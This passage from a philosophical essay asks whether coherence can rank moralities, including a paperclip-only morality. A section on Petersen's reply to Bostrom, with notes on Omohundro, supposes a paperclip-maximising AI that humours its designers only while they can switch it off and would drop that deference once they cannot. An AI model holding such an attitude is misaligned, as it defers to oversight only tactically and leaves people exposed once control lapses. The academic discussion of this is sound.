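People also think they ought to follow the evidence, which the formula leaves out. To explain this, Lenman imagines a book of accurate facts about how to catch fish. Highly intelligent cows admire the research but have little use for it, because they eat grass. Equally intelligent seals treat the same facts as standards for catching fish well. Facts about evidence matter to people in the way the book matters to the seals, because people want to get things right. When people say that someone ought to follow the evidence, they express support for that aim, and Lenman sees nothing here that an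 expressivist can't explain.

Christopher Cowie (2020), in *The Argument From Analogy*, also concludes that moral judgements are too unlike judgements about evidence for Cuneo's argument to work. An error theorist can therefore still say that some beliefs are better supported than others. Cowie doesn't claim to have proved the error theory, but he thinks it may be true and that, if it is, people would have to live with its worrying consequences.

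If Cowie and Heathwood are right, Claire can call astrologers unreasonable without believing in moral facts. It doesn't follow that she can call Martin unreasonable, because without moral facts neither of his beliefs can have better evidence than the other. So the most convincing way to separate reasons for belief from moral reasons defends judgements about evidence but not the ranking of moralities.

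Claire can call Martin irrational only by appealing to a requirement on how his attitudes fit together that applies even where there is no evidence for any of them. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a reason to obey such requirements. If Claire thinks Martin has a reason to obey this one whatever he wants, she accepts the kind of authority that made moral facts look strange. She can still reject moral facts, but not on the ground that nothing could have that authority. She would need a reason more specific to morality, such as the depth of moral disagreement. The commenter on Ngo's post drew much the same conclusion. He thought that facts about reasons for belief make moral facts easier to accept, but that if morality turned out to be a random collection of considerations, there might be facts about reasons for belief and no moral facts.

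### Telling Martin that he is mistaken

Claire can assert the ranking claim without believing in any truth independent of everyone's attitudes. What she gives up by doing so depends on what she means by the claim, and the difference is clearest in what she can say to Martin.

Claire might mean that a coherent morality would give Martin clearer guidance, or more of something else he wants. This is a claim about means, so it can be true even if nothing is valuable in itself. Martin may be mistaken if he wants guidance and thinks his contradiction doesn't get in the way. But if he doesn't want guidance, he has made no mistake, and Claire has to stop criticising him.

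Ngo defended this sort of reading in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He thought most Bayesians believe their method is best for anyone who wants to understand the world, and few believe people should use it whatever their goals. Only the second belief commits someone to normative realism. He compared the first to saying that if you want to murder someone without getting caught, you should plan carefully, which nobody would take as encouragement to murder.

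Garfinkel replied that people who use the word "if" may still be making a recommendation. In his example, Alice says that meat is the most effective source of protein, so if people want protein, they should eat meat. Bob answers that people shouldn't eat meat, however much they care about protein. If Alice thinks Bob has disagreed with her, she must have been doing more than describing a means. Ngo answered that she might only have assumed that her listeners had the usual goals.

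Claire can use Garfinkel's example to find out what she meant by her ranking. Suppose Martin says, "I agree that I'd get clearer guidance if I dropped one of my beliefs, but I still shouldn't drop either." If Claire has nothing to add, her ranking was about means to an end, but if she thinks he is still getting something wrong, it was about something else.

Claire might instead be expressing her own standard. She favours coherent moralities, even for people who don't favour them, and she opposes Martin's indifference. On a quasi-realist view, she can say that he is mistaken, and that coherence would still be better even if nobody cared about it, since she can disapprove of incoherence in an imagined world where everyone likes it. But Martin can call her mistaken in the same sense. If Claire hoped something besides their attitudes would settle which of them is right, she has to give up that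 hope.

Cuneo objects that quasi-realists have to deny that there are normative facts when they describe the world dispassionately. Lenman thinks this misunderstands them. From a timeless point of view, it isn't false that today is Monday, because nobody with that point of view could have the thought. Similarly, a purely passive observer would have no use for the concept of a better morality, so he couldn't deny that some moralities are better. This is a fair reply to Cuneo, but it won't help Claire persuade Martin, who isn't a passive observer and has attitudes of his own.

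Many people probably mean a mixture of these things. A commenter, ESRogs, suggested that someone who calls one action better than another is expressing an attitude, predicting consequences, and assuming that the listener will care about them. He compared this to a physicist saying that two things happened at the same time. She knows that there is no absolute simultaneity, but nobody accuses her of contradicting herself, because they know roughly what she means. If Claire means "better" in this way, Martin can be mistaken about the consequences of his contradiction, but not about whether to care about them.

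Claire could also say that incoherent values aren't really values. Ngo considered a similar view, that words such as "goals" and "beliefs" make sense only for agents who are coherent in the Bayesian sense. He compared it to the view that mathematics doesn't work without a particular set of axioms. Someone could hold that view without any opinion on whether the axioms are true. On the strictest version, the ranking claim doesn't apply to Martin, because he has no values about killing.

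Lenman describes a milder and more plausible version for beliefs. A person's attitudes count as beliefs only if she generally forms them with some regard for the truth, but a few of them can be wishful thinking. If the same goes for values, a person could be incoherent about some things but not about everything. Martin's general opposition to killing would still count as a value despite his exception for executions. Claire could then explain why a completely incoherent person has no values, but not why Martin should remove his one contradiction.

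### Dworkin's argument from inside morality

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin argued that people can defend a moral judgement only with other moral judgements, and that it needs no further support. On his view, torture is wrong because of the victims' pain and humiliation, and we don't need to find moral particles, which he jokingly called "morons", to show that it is wrong.

Dworkin applied the same rule to sceptics. Someone who says that no act is ever wrong implies that torture isn't wrong, which he regarded as a moral opinion that needs a moral defence. He relied on a principle he took from Hume, that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts about the world alone. If so, a sceptic can't show that nobody has any duties just by observing that the universe contains no moral particles.

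Coherence is central to this theory. The title comes from an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing, which for Dworkin was that values form a unity. He thought people work out what justice requires partly by asking what equality and liberty require, and vice versa, so someone whose convictions conflict has more thinking to do. Claire could also give a simpler moral argument. If Martin votes on a law that will put people to death, he owes them a principle he is willing to apply to everyone, and he doesn't have one.

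On this reading, Martin is mistaken even if he doesn't care about coherence, just as a cruel man is mistaken about cruelty. Claire can say so without first settling any metaphysical questions. But she has to give up her original view that no morality is correct, because Dworkin will treat it as a moral claim and ask her to reconcile it with her criticism of Martin. She also can't offer her ranking as a neutral test of moralities, because anyone who rejects her other moral convictions may reject the ranking too.

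It is doubtful whether Dworkin avoids robust realism. He accepted, as robust realists do, that torture would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Unlike many of them, he treated this as another moral claim rather than a theory about what the world contains.

An error theorist will probably object that Dworkin has misdescribed her. An atheist can deny that God forbids dancing without thinking that God permits it. Similarly, the error theorist denies that torture is wrong without calling it permissible, since she thinks there are no moral permissions either. Dworkin could answer that she still has to decide whether anything counts against torturing people, and that if she says nothing does, she has taken a moral position. That is a good answer to someone asking how to live, but it is less convincing to someone asking only whether moral claims are ever true, because she may hate torture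 as much as Dworkin did.

The table compares these readings with the two that need a more demanding kind of truth.

| Reading of the ranking claim | What it presupposes | Whom it binds | Is Martin mistaken if he rejects it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent moral systems are likelier to be true | Minimal moral realism | Anyone who wants true moral beliefs | Yes, at least about consistency |
| Reason requires coherence, whatever anyone values | A truth about rationality that depends on nobody's attitudes | Everyone | Yes, about rationality |
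| Coherent moral systems serve certain aims better | Facts about which means serve those aims | People who have the aims | Only if he is wrong about the means |
| The speaker favours coherent moral systems for everyone | The speaker's attitude, and an explanation of how attitudes can conflict | The speaker, and others who share the attitude | By Claire's standard, but not by his own |
| Coherence is part of valuing | An account of what valuing is | Everyone who has values, but only up to a point | Only about what valuing involves |
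| Coherent moral systems are better for moral reasons | Other moral convictions, which need no support from outside morality | Everyone | Yes, morally |

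## Whether coherence can rule out a morality in which only paperclips matter

Claire has so far used coherence only against Martin, whose morality contradicts itself. She will find it harder to use against Nora, who thinks that there should be as many paperclips as possible and that nothing else matters.

### How paperclip morality scores

Sayre-McCord's three conditions for a coherent theory are consistency, connectedness and completeness.

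Nora's only principle is to do whatever leads to the most paperclips. If two actions would lead to the same number, she may do either. Her duties can't conflict as Mary's two promises did, because a promise matters to her only if keeping it leads to more paperclips. So her morality is consistent. It is also connected, since that principle justifies everything else she recommends, from mining iron to paying suppliers on time. And it is complete, because for any two actions, either one leads to more paperclips or both lead to the same number. To decide whether to lie to save a life, for example, she would consider how many paperclips the person would go on to make.

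Utilitarianism also has a single principle, but its supporters have to say what happiness is, how to compare one person's with another's, and whether total or average happiness matters. That last choice leads to Parfit's puzzle about the three worlds. Nora avoids the puzzle because paperclips don't have better or worse lives, so on her view 400 of them are better than 100.

She does have to define a paperclip, but she can stipulate that it is a piece of steel wire of a certain length and shape. Some problems affect both theories. For example, if the universe will contain infinitely many paperclips, or infinitely many happy people, whatever anyone does, neither principle gives obvious advice. On Sayre-McCord's conditions, then, paperclip morality does at least as well as utilitarianism.

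### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

In 1999, Allan Gibbard described a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Suppose a utilitarian could rank every action by how much happiness it produces, counting suffering as negative happiness. A Caligula who measured suffering in the same way could reverse her ranking and use it as his own. If her ranking has no gaps or circles, neither does his, so a test for gaps and circles alone can't pass one and fail the other.

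Sharon Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics" in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to a man Parfit imagined who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Once Tuesday comes, he minds it as much as anyone. He would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain next Wednesday, and no false belief explains his choice. Parfit thought this showed that some preferences are irrational in themselves. If so, a preference for paperclips over people might be irrational too.

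Street thinks the details of the case matter. In Petersen's account, Street calls the person Hortense and imagines her booking surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, even though that self will know every detail of the plan. Hortense does seem incoherent, but that is because her aims change twice a week.

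Street's other character, Indy, has stable preferences. Because of some odd evolutionary history, he changes psychologically every Tuesday. He still feels pain that day but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk, and on other days he knows this will happen. It seems sensible for Indy to book his operation for a Tuesday.

Chappell (2009) objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that Indy doesn't really care about Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because the pain had stopped bothering him. So he may only want to avoid being bothered. Chappell prefers to imagine a man whose pain would feel the same on any day, and who discounts pain on Tuesdays only because it is Tuesday. This man can choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, during which a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering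 on Wednesday. By definition he chooses the intense suffering, and Chappell finds this as irrational as ever.

Most people will agree with Chappell, but it is hard to find any conflict among this man's preferences. He ranks possible weeks by how much he suffers on the other six days, and he can stick to that ranking all week. He seems irrational because we think agony matters whenever it happens. That may be a good reason to criticise him, but it is a judgement about what matters, and Nora doesn't think agony matters on any day.

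### Hare and the fanatic

R. M. Hare tried to draw stronger conclusions from consistency by asking what people commit themselves to when they say "ought". In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors. B is tempted to say that he ought to imprison A.

1. If B ought to imprison A for not paying, then anyone in the same situation ought to do the same, because moral judgements apply to all cases that are alike in their general features.
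2. C is in the same situation with respect to B, so C ought to imprison B.
3. Anyone who sincerely accepts that something ought to happen wants it to happen, at least on balance.
4. B doesn't want to go to prison.

So B can't sincerely judge that he ought to imprison A. The argument holds even if B isn't actually in debt, because he also has to accept his principle for the imaginary case in which he and A change places.

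Hare saw that this argument wouldn't work on everyone. He imagined a Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews and then discovers that his own parents were Jewish. Most people would then give up the principle, but a fanatic would say that he and his family should die too. The fanatic accepts his principle from every position, so he meets all of the argument's requirements.

Nora is a fanatic in this sense. Her principle doesn't mention any particular person or group, so no one can accuse her of making an exception for herself. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for a few paperclips. If extracting it were efficient, Nora would want someone to extract hers.

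In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare further argued that anyone who fully knows what another person's suffering is like will want, as strongly as that person does, not to suffer like that if they were in that person's place. Nora would therefore acquire a wish on behalf of each person she might melt down. If there were 1,000 such people and each wish had a strength of 10, her wish for paperclips would need a strength of more than 10,000 to outweigh them. Hare accepted that a fanatic's preference would prevail if it were strong enough, but he thought such fanatics were very unlikely to exist.

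Nora can deny that knowledge of someone's suffering has this effect, since a skilled torturer may know very well how his victim feels. She can also object to having her moral view weighed as one more preference, because she thinks the number of paperclips should settle what to do, however strongly people feel about it. To answer her, Hare needs the premise that everyone's preferences count equally according to their strength, which is already most of utilitarianism. He thought the premise followed from the meaning of moral words, but Nora seems to understand "ought" without accepting it.

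Tests like Hare's leave many questions unsettled even in ordinary disputes. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, points out that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can each claim to have universalisable reasons.

### Korsgaard on valuing anything at all

Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. Her argument is roughly as follows.

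1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons to act.
2. Their reasons come from how they think of themselves, for example as a mother, a friend or a citizen. Korsgaard calls these descriptions practical identities.
3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reason to do one thing and not another.
4. She needs them because she is human, in the sense of being a creature that reflects and has to have reasons. So if she takes any of her identities seriously, she must value her own humanity.
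5. Reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so they can't have force for one person only. If she values her own humanity, she must value other people's too.

If the argument works, Nora's morality is incoherent after all, because she can't value paperclips without valuing the people she would melt down.

Gibbard introduced his Caligula in reply to Korsgaard. The example doesn't refute her by itself, since people can describe something impossible, such as a largest prime number, without noticing. To show that Caligula is possible, we need to find a step in her argument that he can reject without contradicting himself.

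Nora can accept the first three steps and think of herself as a servant of the paperclips. In step 4, she can agree that she needs her capacity for reflection, but she also needs a furnace, and she values both only as means. Korsgaard would reply that the furnace is a mere tool, whereas Nora's humanity gives value to everything she cares about. But Nora doesn't think paperclips get their value from her humanity, because she thinks they would have mattered even if no human being had ever existed. She may be wrong, but Korsgaard needs a separate argument to show it.

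Step 5 is just as doubtful. Korsgaard imagines a stranger asking his tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. She thinks the tormentor can't hear these words as mere noise, and that in understanding them he acknowledges a reason to stop. But Caligula understands them. He knows that his victim has a reason to want the pain to end, and that is part of what he enjoys. It doesn't follow that Caligula has that reason himself, any more than a chess player has a reason to help her opponent just because she can see what he is trying to do.

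In *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, a doctoral thesis that defends Street's kind of constructivism, Barros (2019) also found that Korsgaard's position lacked adequate support. Someone may still repair steps 4 and 5, but until then coherence doesn't require Nora to value anyone.

### Smith's hope that desires would converge

Michael Smith took another approach in *The Moral Problem* (1994), holding that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person knows all the relevant facts, has no false beliefs, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as possible. According to Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith also held that there are truths about reasons only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would.

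Suppose a woman wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a man who has fallen on a train. She can unify these desires by adding a general desire to help anyone in need, and this may lead her to help people she had ignored. Smith hoped that people who kept unifying their desires in this way would come to want the same things. He found some encouragement in history, since people have come to agree on moral questions that once divided them, such as slavery.

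Nora can unify her desires by the same method. She wants more paperclips in Leeds and more in Cardiff, so she adds a general desire for more paperclips everywhere. Both women now have more unified desires, but Nora is no closer to wanting to help anyone.

Sobel argues that Smith hasn't adequately justified either of his claims. Street's theory would explain why convergence might fail. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her view that when people share reasons, it is because of "contingent similarities in people's evaluative starting points and circumstances". The people who came to agree about slavery already had much in common, including some sympathy and a dislike of pain, so their agreement is little evidence of where someone who initially valued only paperclips would end up.

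Smith's theory also requires all fully rational people to agree, so one who had no desire to act morally would be enough to cast doubt on all moral facts. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses a possible example, the philosopher Gilbert Harman's invented case of a successful criminal who doesn't accept that he should avoid harming people outside his organisation. It finds Smith's reply to Harman inadequate. If Nora could be fully rational, Smith would have to conclude that nobody else has a reason, in his sense of "reason", to spare people either.

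Smith could avoid this by including more in the idea of full rationality. According to Petersen, Smith concluded in a 2009 paper on Parfit's example that there is no clear line between theories that require only good procedure and theories that also specify what to want. Smith could then say that no fully rational person would care only about paperclips. But if his reason is that paperclips aren't worth caring about, coherence is no longer what excludes Nora's morality.

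In 2024, Smith himself rejected the book's account of how to criticise desires for things wanted for their own sake, and looked for a better one in the nature of agency. If he finds one there, he will have to deal with Enoch's question of why anyone should care about being an agent.

### Petersen's route from paperclips to everyone else

Petersen thinks even a machine whose goal was to make paperclips might reason its way to ethics. He is replying to Bostrom, so his argument concerns artificial minds, but much of it would apply to Nora too.

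1. The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to act on. It doesn't settle whether C-clamps count, or paperclips in a computer simulation, or paperclips that nobody could ever use because all the paper and people have become paperclips too.
2. Programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal is.
3. It would do this by looking for the most coherent combination of goals and beliefs about the world.
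4. Coherence applies over time, so the machine's plans have to fit with what it will want later. Otherwise it would be at war with itself, like Hortense.
5. For a machine that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. What connects them is that they pursue the same goal, which Petersen describes as sharing a "teleological thread".
6. The thread also runs backwards. Just as the machine aims its successors at its own goals, its designers aimed it at theirs. It should therefore fill in its goal in a way that fits with what they wanted, which was probably useful paperclips.
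7. The designers in turn have threads connecting them with other people, and there are no sharp lines between these threads. So the machine has to make its goal cohere with everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that to do this just is to reason ethically.

Petersen offers step 3 as an answer to a puzzle about how anyone could learn a final goal, meaning one that isn't a means to another. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to show what its real goal was all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Yet Scrooge seems to have learned something when he comes to prefer warmth and company to money. Petersen suggests that coherence can guide such changes without itself being a goal.

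The first three steps are plausible for someone with a vague goal, but Nora can make hers precise. Petersen admits that a programmer might do the same by specifying the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip. If that were enough to get a superintelligence going, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

The step from successors to predecessors is weaker. Hortense has to take account of what she will want on Tuesday because her Tuesday self can cancel the operation, but her past selves can't cancel anything. A machine might have to humour its designers if they could still switch it off, but that would be prudence, and the reason would disappear once they couldn't. Petersen says that learning its predecessors' goals is highly relevant to learning its own, and "maybe the same thing". It may well be relevant, since people's intentions help to explain what they meant by "paperclip". But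 someone can know her predecessors' goals and coherently reject them, as when a woman becomes a vegetarian knowing that her parents had her so that someone would inherit the family butcher's shop.

The last step depends on what connects a thread. If it is a shared goal, as step 5 suggests, then people who don't want the world turned into paperclips aren't part of Nora's thread, and her plans can be coherent without them. If it is only a chain of causes, then nearly everyone may be part of her thread, but the argument about Hortense no longer applies, because Nora doesn't need the cooperation of everyone who has influenced her in the way Hortense needed her future self's. The lack of sharp lines between threads doesn't help either, since some cases can still be clear, just as midnight is clearly night even though no sharp line separates night from day.

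Suppose Nora nevertheless has to start with everyone's goals and make them coherent. Billions of people want to live, which conflicts with her plan to turn their iron into paperclips. She could remove the conflict either by giving up paperclips or by discarding everyone else's wish to live. Coherence alone doesn't determine which goals she should keep. If Petersen requires her to give everyone's goals equal weight, he gets an ethical result, but only because he has added an ethical principle.

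Petersen points out that his premises are much less likely to all be true than any one of them is, and he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. Six independent premises, each with an 82% chance of being true, would have roughly that chance of all being true.

### Whether constructivists allow too many reasons

A coherent paperclip lover like Nora is most awkward for constructivists such as Street, who think that a person's reasons come from her own values. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes two familiar complaints about constructivism. The theory seems to give people too many reasons, including Caligula's reason to torture, and too few, because someone who saw no reason to save a drowning child, even if she would lose nothing by it, might not have one. Both complaints apply to Nora. She would have a reason to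 melt down hospital beds to make paperclips, and no reason to rescue a child unless the child would help make more of them.

Greif points out that, on Street's theory, people can be mistaken about their reasons only if they are wrong about the facts or hold a value that fails by the standard of their other values. Nora might buy aluminium thinking it was steel, but she has only one value, so she has no others to test it against. Someone who loved both paperclips and her children would be more likely to discover that she was mistaken.

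Street can't simply exclude cruel values either, because someone with violent or manipulative values is still valuing something. Greif concludes that Street's theory is a form of relativism, in which moral truths vary between individuals.

Street does think that one conclusion follows from every possible set of values, which is that constructivism is true. Guardo argues that even this doesn't follow if, as Street also thinks, reasons for belief depend on a person's values. He imagines Shannon, who usually believes what the evidence makes likely but thinks she shouldn't when the belief would make her severely depressed. Street's argument for constructivism relies on the alternative being a bleak scepticism about value. It wouldn't work on Shannon, because she sees no reason to draw the sceptical conclusion. If Guardo is right, no truths about reasons follow from every point of view, so it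 would be surprising if a duty to spare people did.

Some constructivists accept what their view implies about Caligula and try to make it less embarrassing. Barros appeals to a theory of language called non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, "Caligula ought to stop" has the same meaning whoever says it, but whether it is true can depend on the speaker's values. Caligula and his critics therefore really disagree, even though what each says may be true by their own standards. This explains how people can condemn him without talking past him, but it doesn't give him a reason to stop.

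One can also separate what is morally wrong from what a person has reason to do. A commenter on a blog post by the pseudonymous exapologist (2013), *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, reports that Street suggests something like this about Caligula. We could then call his tortures wrong while admitting that he has every reason to carry them out. The commenter notes that this may leave moral truths independent of everyone's attitudes, although truths about reasons aren't. That would be odd for a constructivist, who set out to explain value without attitude-independent truths. The blogger prefers to tie reasons to the basic values of a species. On that view, Nora might have human reasons that she doesn't recognise, but an intelligent machine that loved paperclips would not have those reasons.

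### Bringing in considered judgements

A defender of coherence can also say that it is necessary but not sufficient, because a good morality must also fit our considered judgements, as reflective equilibrium requires. Most people are more confident that it is wrong to melt down a hospital bed with a patient in it than they are of any moral theory. Paperclip morality contradicts that judgement and many others, so it fails this second requirement however coherent it is.

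Maclure gives a constructivist version of this reply. He adds reflective equilibrium to Street's theory and starts from judgements that he thinks our societies couldn't easily give up, such as that all human beings have equal dignity and that child abuse is unconscionable. One person can reject these judgements, but he can't make everyone else abandon them, and other people will blame him if he acts on that rejection.

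Maclure uses medically assisted dying to illustrate how settled judgements can help with harder questions. Many people accept that competent patients may refuse life-saving treatment, and that doctors may put dying patients into a coma to relieve their pain. They can then ask whether a ban on assisted dying fits these judgements. Nora can't take part in this reasoning because she doesn't accept the judgements it starts from.

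People often phrase the reply as "coherence is necessary but not sufficient". "Necessary" is too strong if it means that any contradiction disqualifies a morality. By most people's standards, a kind neighbour with contradictory views about lying still has a far better morality than Nora.

A more serious problem is that Nora passes the same test, because her morality fits her own considered judgements perfectly, as does that of the man who calmly judges that he must kill at random. So the defender has to explain why her own judgements should count and Nora's shouldn't. The defender could appeal to nearly everyone's agreement with her, but in a town of slaveholders the same appeal would have favoured slavery.

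A realist can say that Nora's judgements are false, but he then has to explain why ours are more reliable. Street argues that this is difficult because natural selection strongly influenced what human beings value. Our ancestors left more descendants if they cared about their children, and this would have been so whether or not children really mattered. If the realist can't connect what evolution favoured with what is true, he has no obvious reason to trust our starting points over Nora's. An anti-realist doesn't have this problem, because she never claimed that her judgements matched an independent truth, but she also can't say that Nora has missed one.

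Claire can still reject Nora's paperclip morality as a guide to life because her other beliefs count against it, just as the man in Sayre-McCord's example rejects a more coherent utilitarian system. She doesn't need Nora's agreement. But part of the appeal of coherence was that people with very different values might all accept it as a test, and Claire is relying on her own conviction that people matter, which Nora doesn't share.

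## Answering someone who measures everything by paperclips

Oscar doesn't share Nora's view that only paperclips matter. He uses the paperclip standard, ranking other people's moralities by how many paperclips adopting them would lead to. Suppose he means adoption by everyone now alive, and counts every paperclip anyone will ever make.

As long as the numbers are finite, Oscar can use this standard to compare any two moral systems, and his comparisons never form a cycle. He gives a moral system no credit for coherence in itself. He welcomes coherence, like good lighting in factories, if it raises output.

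Claire, who thinks coherent moral systems are better, other things equal, might point out that Oscar could rank a contradictory morality above a consistent one. He'll agree, and ask what is wrong with that. If she answers that a contradictory morality gives people no clear guidance, or leads them to condemn Jane and excuse Tom for the same act, he'll ask how many paperclips clear guidance and equal treatment would produce. Her reasons matter only to someone who already judges moralities by something besides paperclips, so she begs the question against him by assuming part of what he disputes. But he also begs the question against her, since he assumes that nothing besides paperclips counts.

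### What Claire might want from a defence

Whether it matters that Claire begs the question depends on what she is trying to do. She might have any of these aims:

- to persuade Oscar to give up his standard
- to show that he is irrational to hold it, even if he never admits this
- to show that she may go on using her own standard although he rejects it

She could do one of these without the others. A smoker who ignores all the evidence that smoking causes cancer may be irrational and still be impossible to persuade. A juror who has weighed the evidence carefully may keep her view even if one colleague never accepts it, and she needn't think him irrational.

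If Claire wants to persuade Oscar, she can't rely on a premise he rejects. She can't use it to show he is irrational either, unless he would be irrational to reject it. But if she only wants to know whether she may keep her standard, she can use her own beliefs, since the question is whether anything she knows gives her a reason to change.

### Oscar needs coherence too

Suppose a thrifty morality would lead to ten billion small paperclips, and a showy one to six billion large ones that contain more steel in total. If Oscar judges by number in the morning and by total weight in the afternoon, he ranks each morality above the other, and nobody can learn from him which to adopt. To have a ranking, he has to settle on one measure.

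Oscar therefore needs consistency, whereas Claire can rank moralities without ever thinking about paperclips. This difference partly answers the suspicion that the demand for coherence is just one more taste, because anyone who ranks anything needs some consistency in the ranking, whatever their tastes.

Claire can add that people use a moral system to rank acts, so an inconsistent one is defective in the same way as an inconsistent standard. Oscar can accept this and still not mind, just as someone who wants people to eat less meat might be glad their knives are blunt.

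Oscar also has a practical reason to be consistent. Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to act like rational economic agents unless something counteracts this tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who wastes time and energy driving round in circles. This is like a money pump, except that no stranger has to make offers. Whatever a system wants, it could have used the wasted resources to get more of it, so even a robot that cares only about chess, or a factory owner who cares only about paperclips, has a reason to remove circular preferences.

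Omohundro thought that a system able to alter itself would look for every weakness an opponent might exploit, including those nobody had exploited yet. He based this on the claim that an agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility, a kind of claim that Elliott Thornley disputes. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, accept that a system could develop in this way but doubt that most would have to. They point out that people aren't fully consistent and mostly avoid being cheated repeatedly. An agent that loses only small amounts has little reason to remake itself. It might even have a reason not to, because an agent that maximises a single quantity sacrifices everything else for the smallest gain in it, and could permanently lose something it cared about but had left out of that quantity.

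This danger is greatest for people who care about many things and can't easily list them. Someone whose only aim was paperclips would have nothing to leave out. So Omohundro's argument works better for that person than for most people whose moralities Claire wants to rank.

Omohundro's argument gives Oscar a reason to keep his own aims consistent, but Oscar is ranking other people's moralities. Suppose the clerks in one town believe they should destroy personal files once a case is closed. They do so, and use a million paperclips a year. The clerks in another town believe they owe it to the public to keep a complete record, and also owe it to each citizen to destroy that record. Every January they shred the files, and every June they feel guilty and reassemble them from copies, so they use two million paperclips a year. If nothing else affects the total, Oscar will prefer the second town's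 morality because its contradiction doubles the demand for paperclips.

Omohundro also observed that people have an incentive to find irrationalities in others and use them to take their money. Oscar could sell trades to the woman whose preferences about Parfit's three worlds go in a circle, and spend the 3 units she pays each round on steel. So the argument that gives him a reason to be coherent can also give him a reason to hope that other people aren't. In other cases he might make more paperclips with coherent neighbours, because they are easier to make contracts with.

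Claire may therefore be able to persuade Oscar to be more consistent himself, and to show that refusing would be irrational by his own standards. But she hasn't given him any reason to agree that coherent moralities are better.

### Whether Oscar has changed the subject

Another possible answer is that Oscar isn't talking about morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, defended a view of this kind in a series of blog posts. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), he describes two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, one works out the sum. The other works out what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks that people who ask what is right resemble the calculator that adds. They are asking a long and complicated question about how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand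 other things. They are not asking what they will decide, or even what they want.

So people couldn't make murder right by taking a pill that made them all like it. The word "right", as we use it now, would still refer to the same things, and murder would still be bad for its victims.

In *No License To Be Human* (2008), Yudkowsky applies this to the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who devote their lives to making correct heaps of pebbles. The correct heaps turn out to be those with a prime number of pebbles. If one Pebblesorter defends a heap of 91, another can change its mind by laying out a row of 13 and a row of 7 at right angles. A human who scatters a heap of 3 isn't denying that 3 is prime. Yudkowsky concludes that humans and Pebblesorters don't disagree about what is right, because the Pebblesorters are talking about prime numbers.

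On this view, Claire and Oscar are like an Englishwoman and an American who argue about whether players in a football match may carry the ball. When Oscar calls the file-shredding town's morality better, he means that it leads to more paperclips, and Claire agrees that it does. When she calls it worse, she is talking about how people fare and treat each other, and Oscar needn't deny what she says.

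But if "morally better" refers to saving lives, making people happy and so on, then someone who ranks moralities only by their coherence has also changed the subject. Yudkowsky himself denies that a decision system is right just because it is consistent. To stay on the subject, Claire has to connect coherence with something moral thought is about, for instance by saying that people with contradictory principles tend to treat others unfairly.

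Oscar can also let her have the word. He can call his ranking "clipworth", much as Enoch's shmagent gives up the title of agent, and ask why anyone should prefer morality to clipworth. A commenter on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* similarly complained that Yudkowsky could have called many other questions moral, and seems to have picked his because it is the one human brains ask. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why he cares about saving children, but that his reason for saving them is that children should live and be happy. This is a sensible account of Yudkowsky's reasons, but Oscar could similarly say that his reason for preferring one morality to another is the paperclips, not the fact that he happens to count them.

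### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that challenges the view that people with different standards are talking about different subjects. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. If a visitor from Twin Earth says "Water isn't H₂O", he isn't contradicting anyone on Earth, because he uses "water" for the other liquid.

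Horgan and Timmons aimed their version at moral naturalists. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains that naturalists need an account of how moral words get their reference. They might say that "right" refers to whichever natural property of actions governs people's practices of praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth this is the property of producing the most happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth also praise, blame and feel guilty, but respect for individual rights governs these practices there. A sheriff can prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. An Earthling says that framing him would be right, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says that it wouldn't be.

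Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Different properties govern the use of moral words on the two planets.
2. If moral facts just were facts about those properties, the Earthling and the visitor would be talking about different things, and their dispute would be merely verbal.
3. But they really do seem to disagree.
4. So moral facts aren't facts about those properties.

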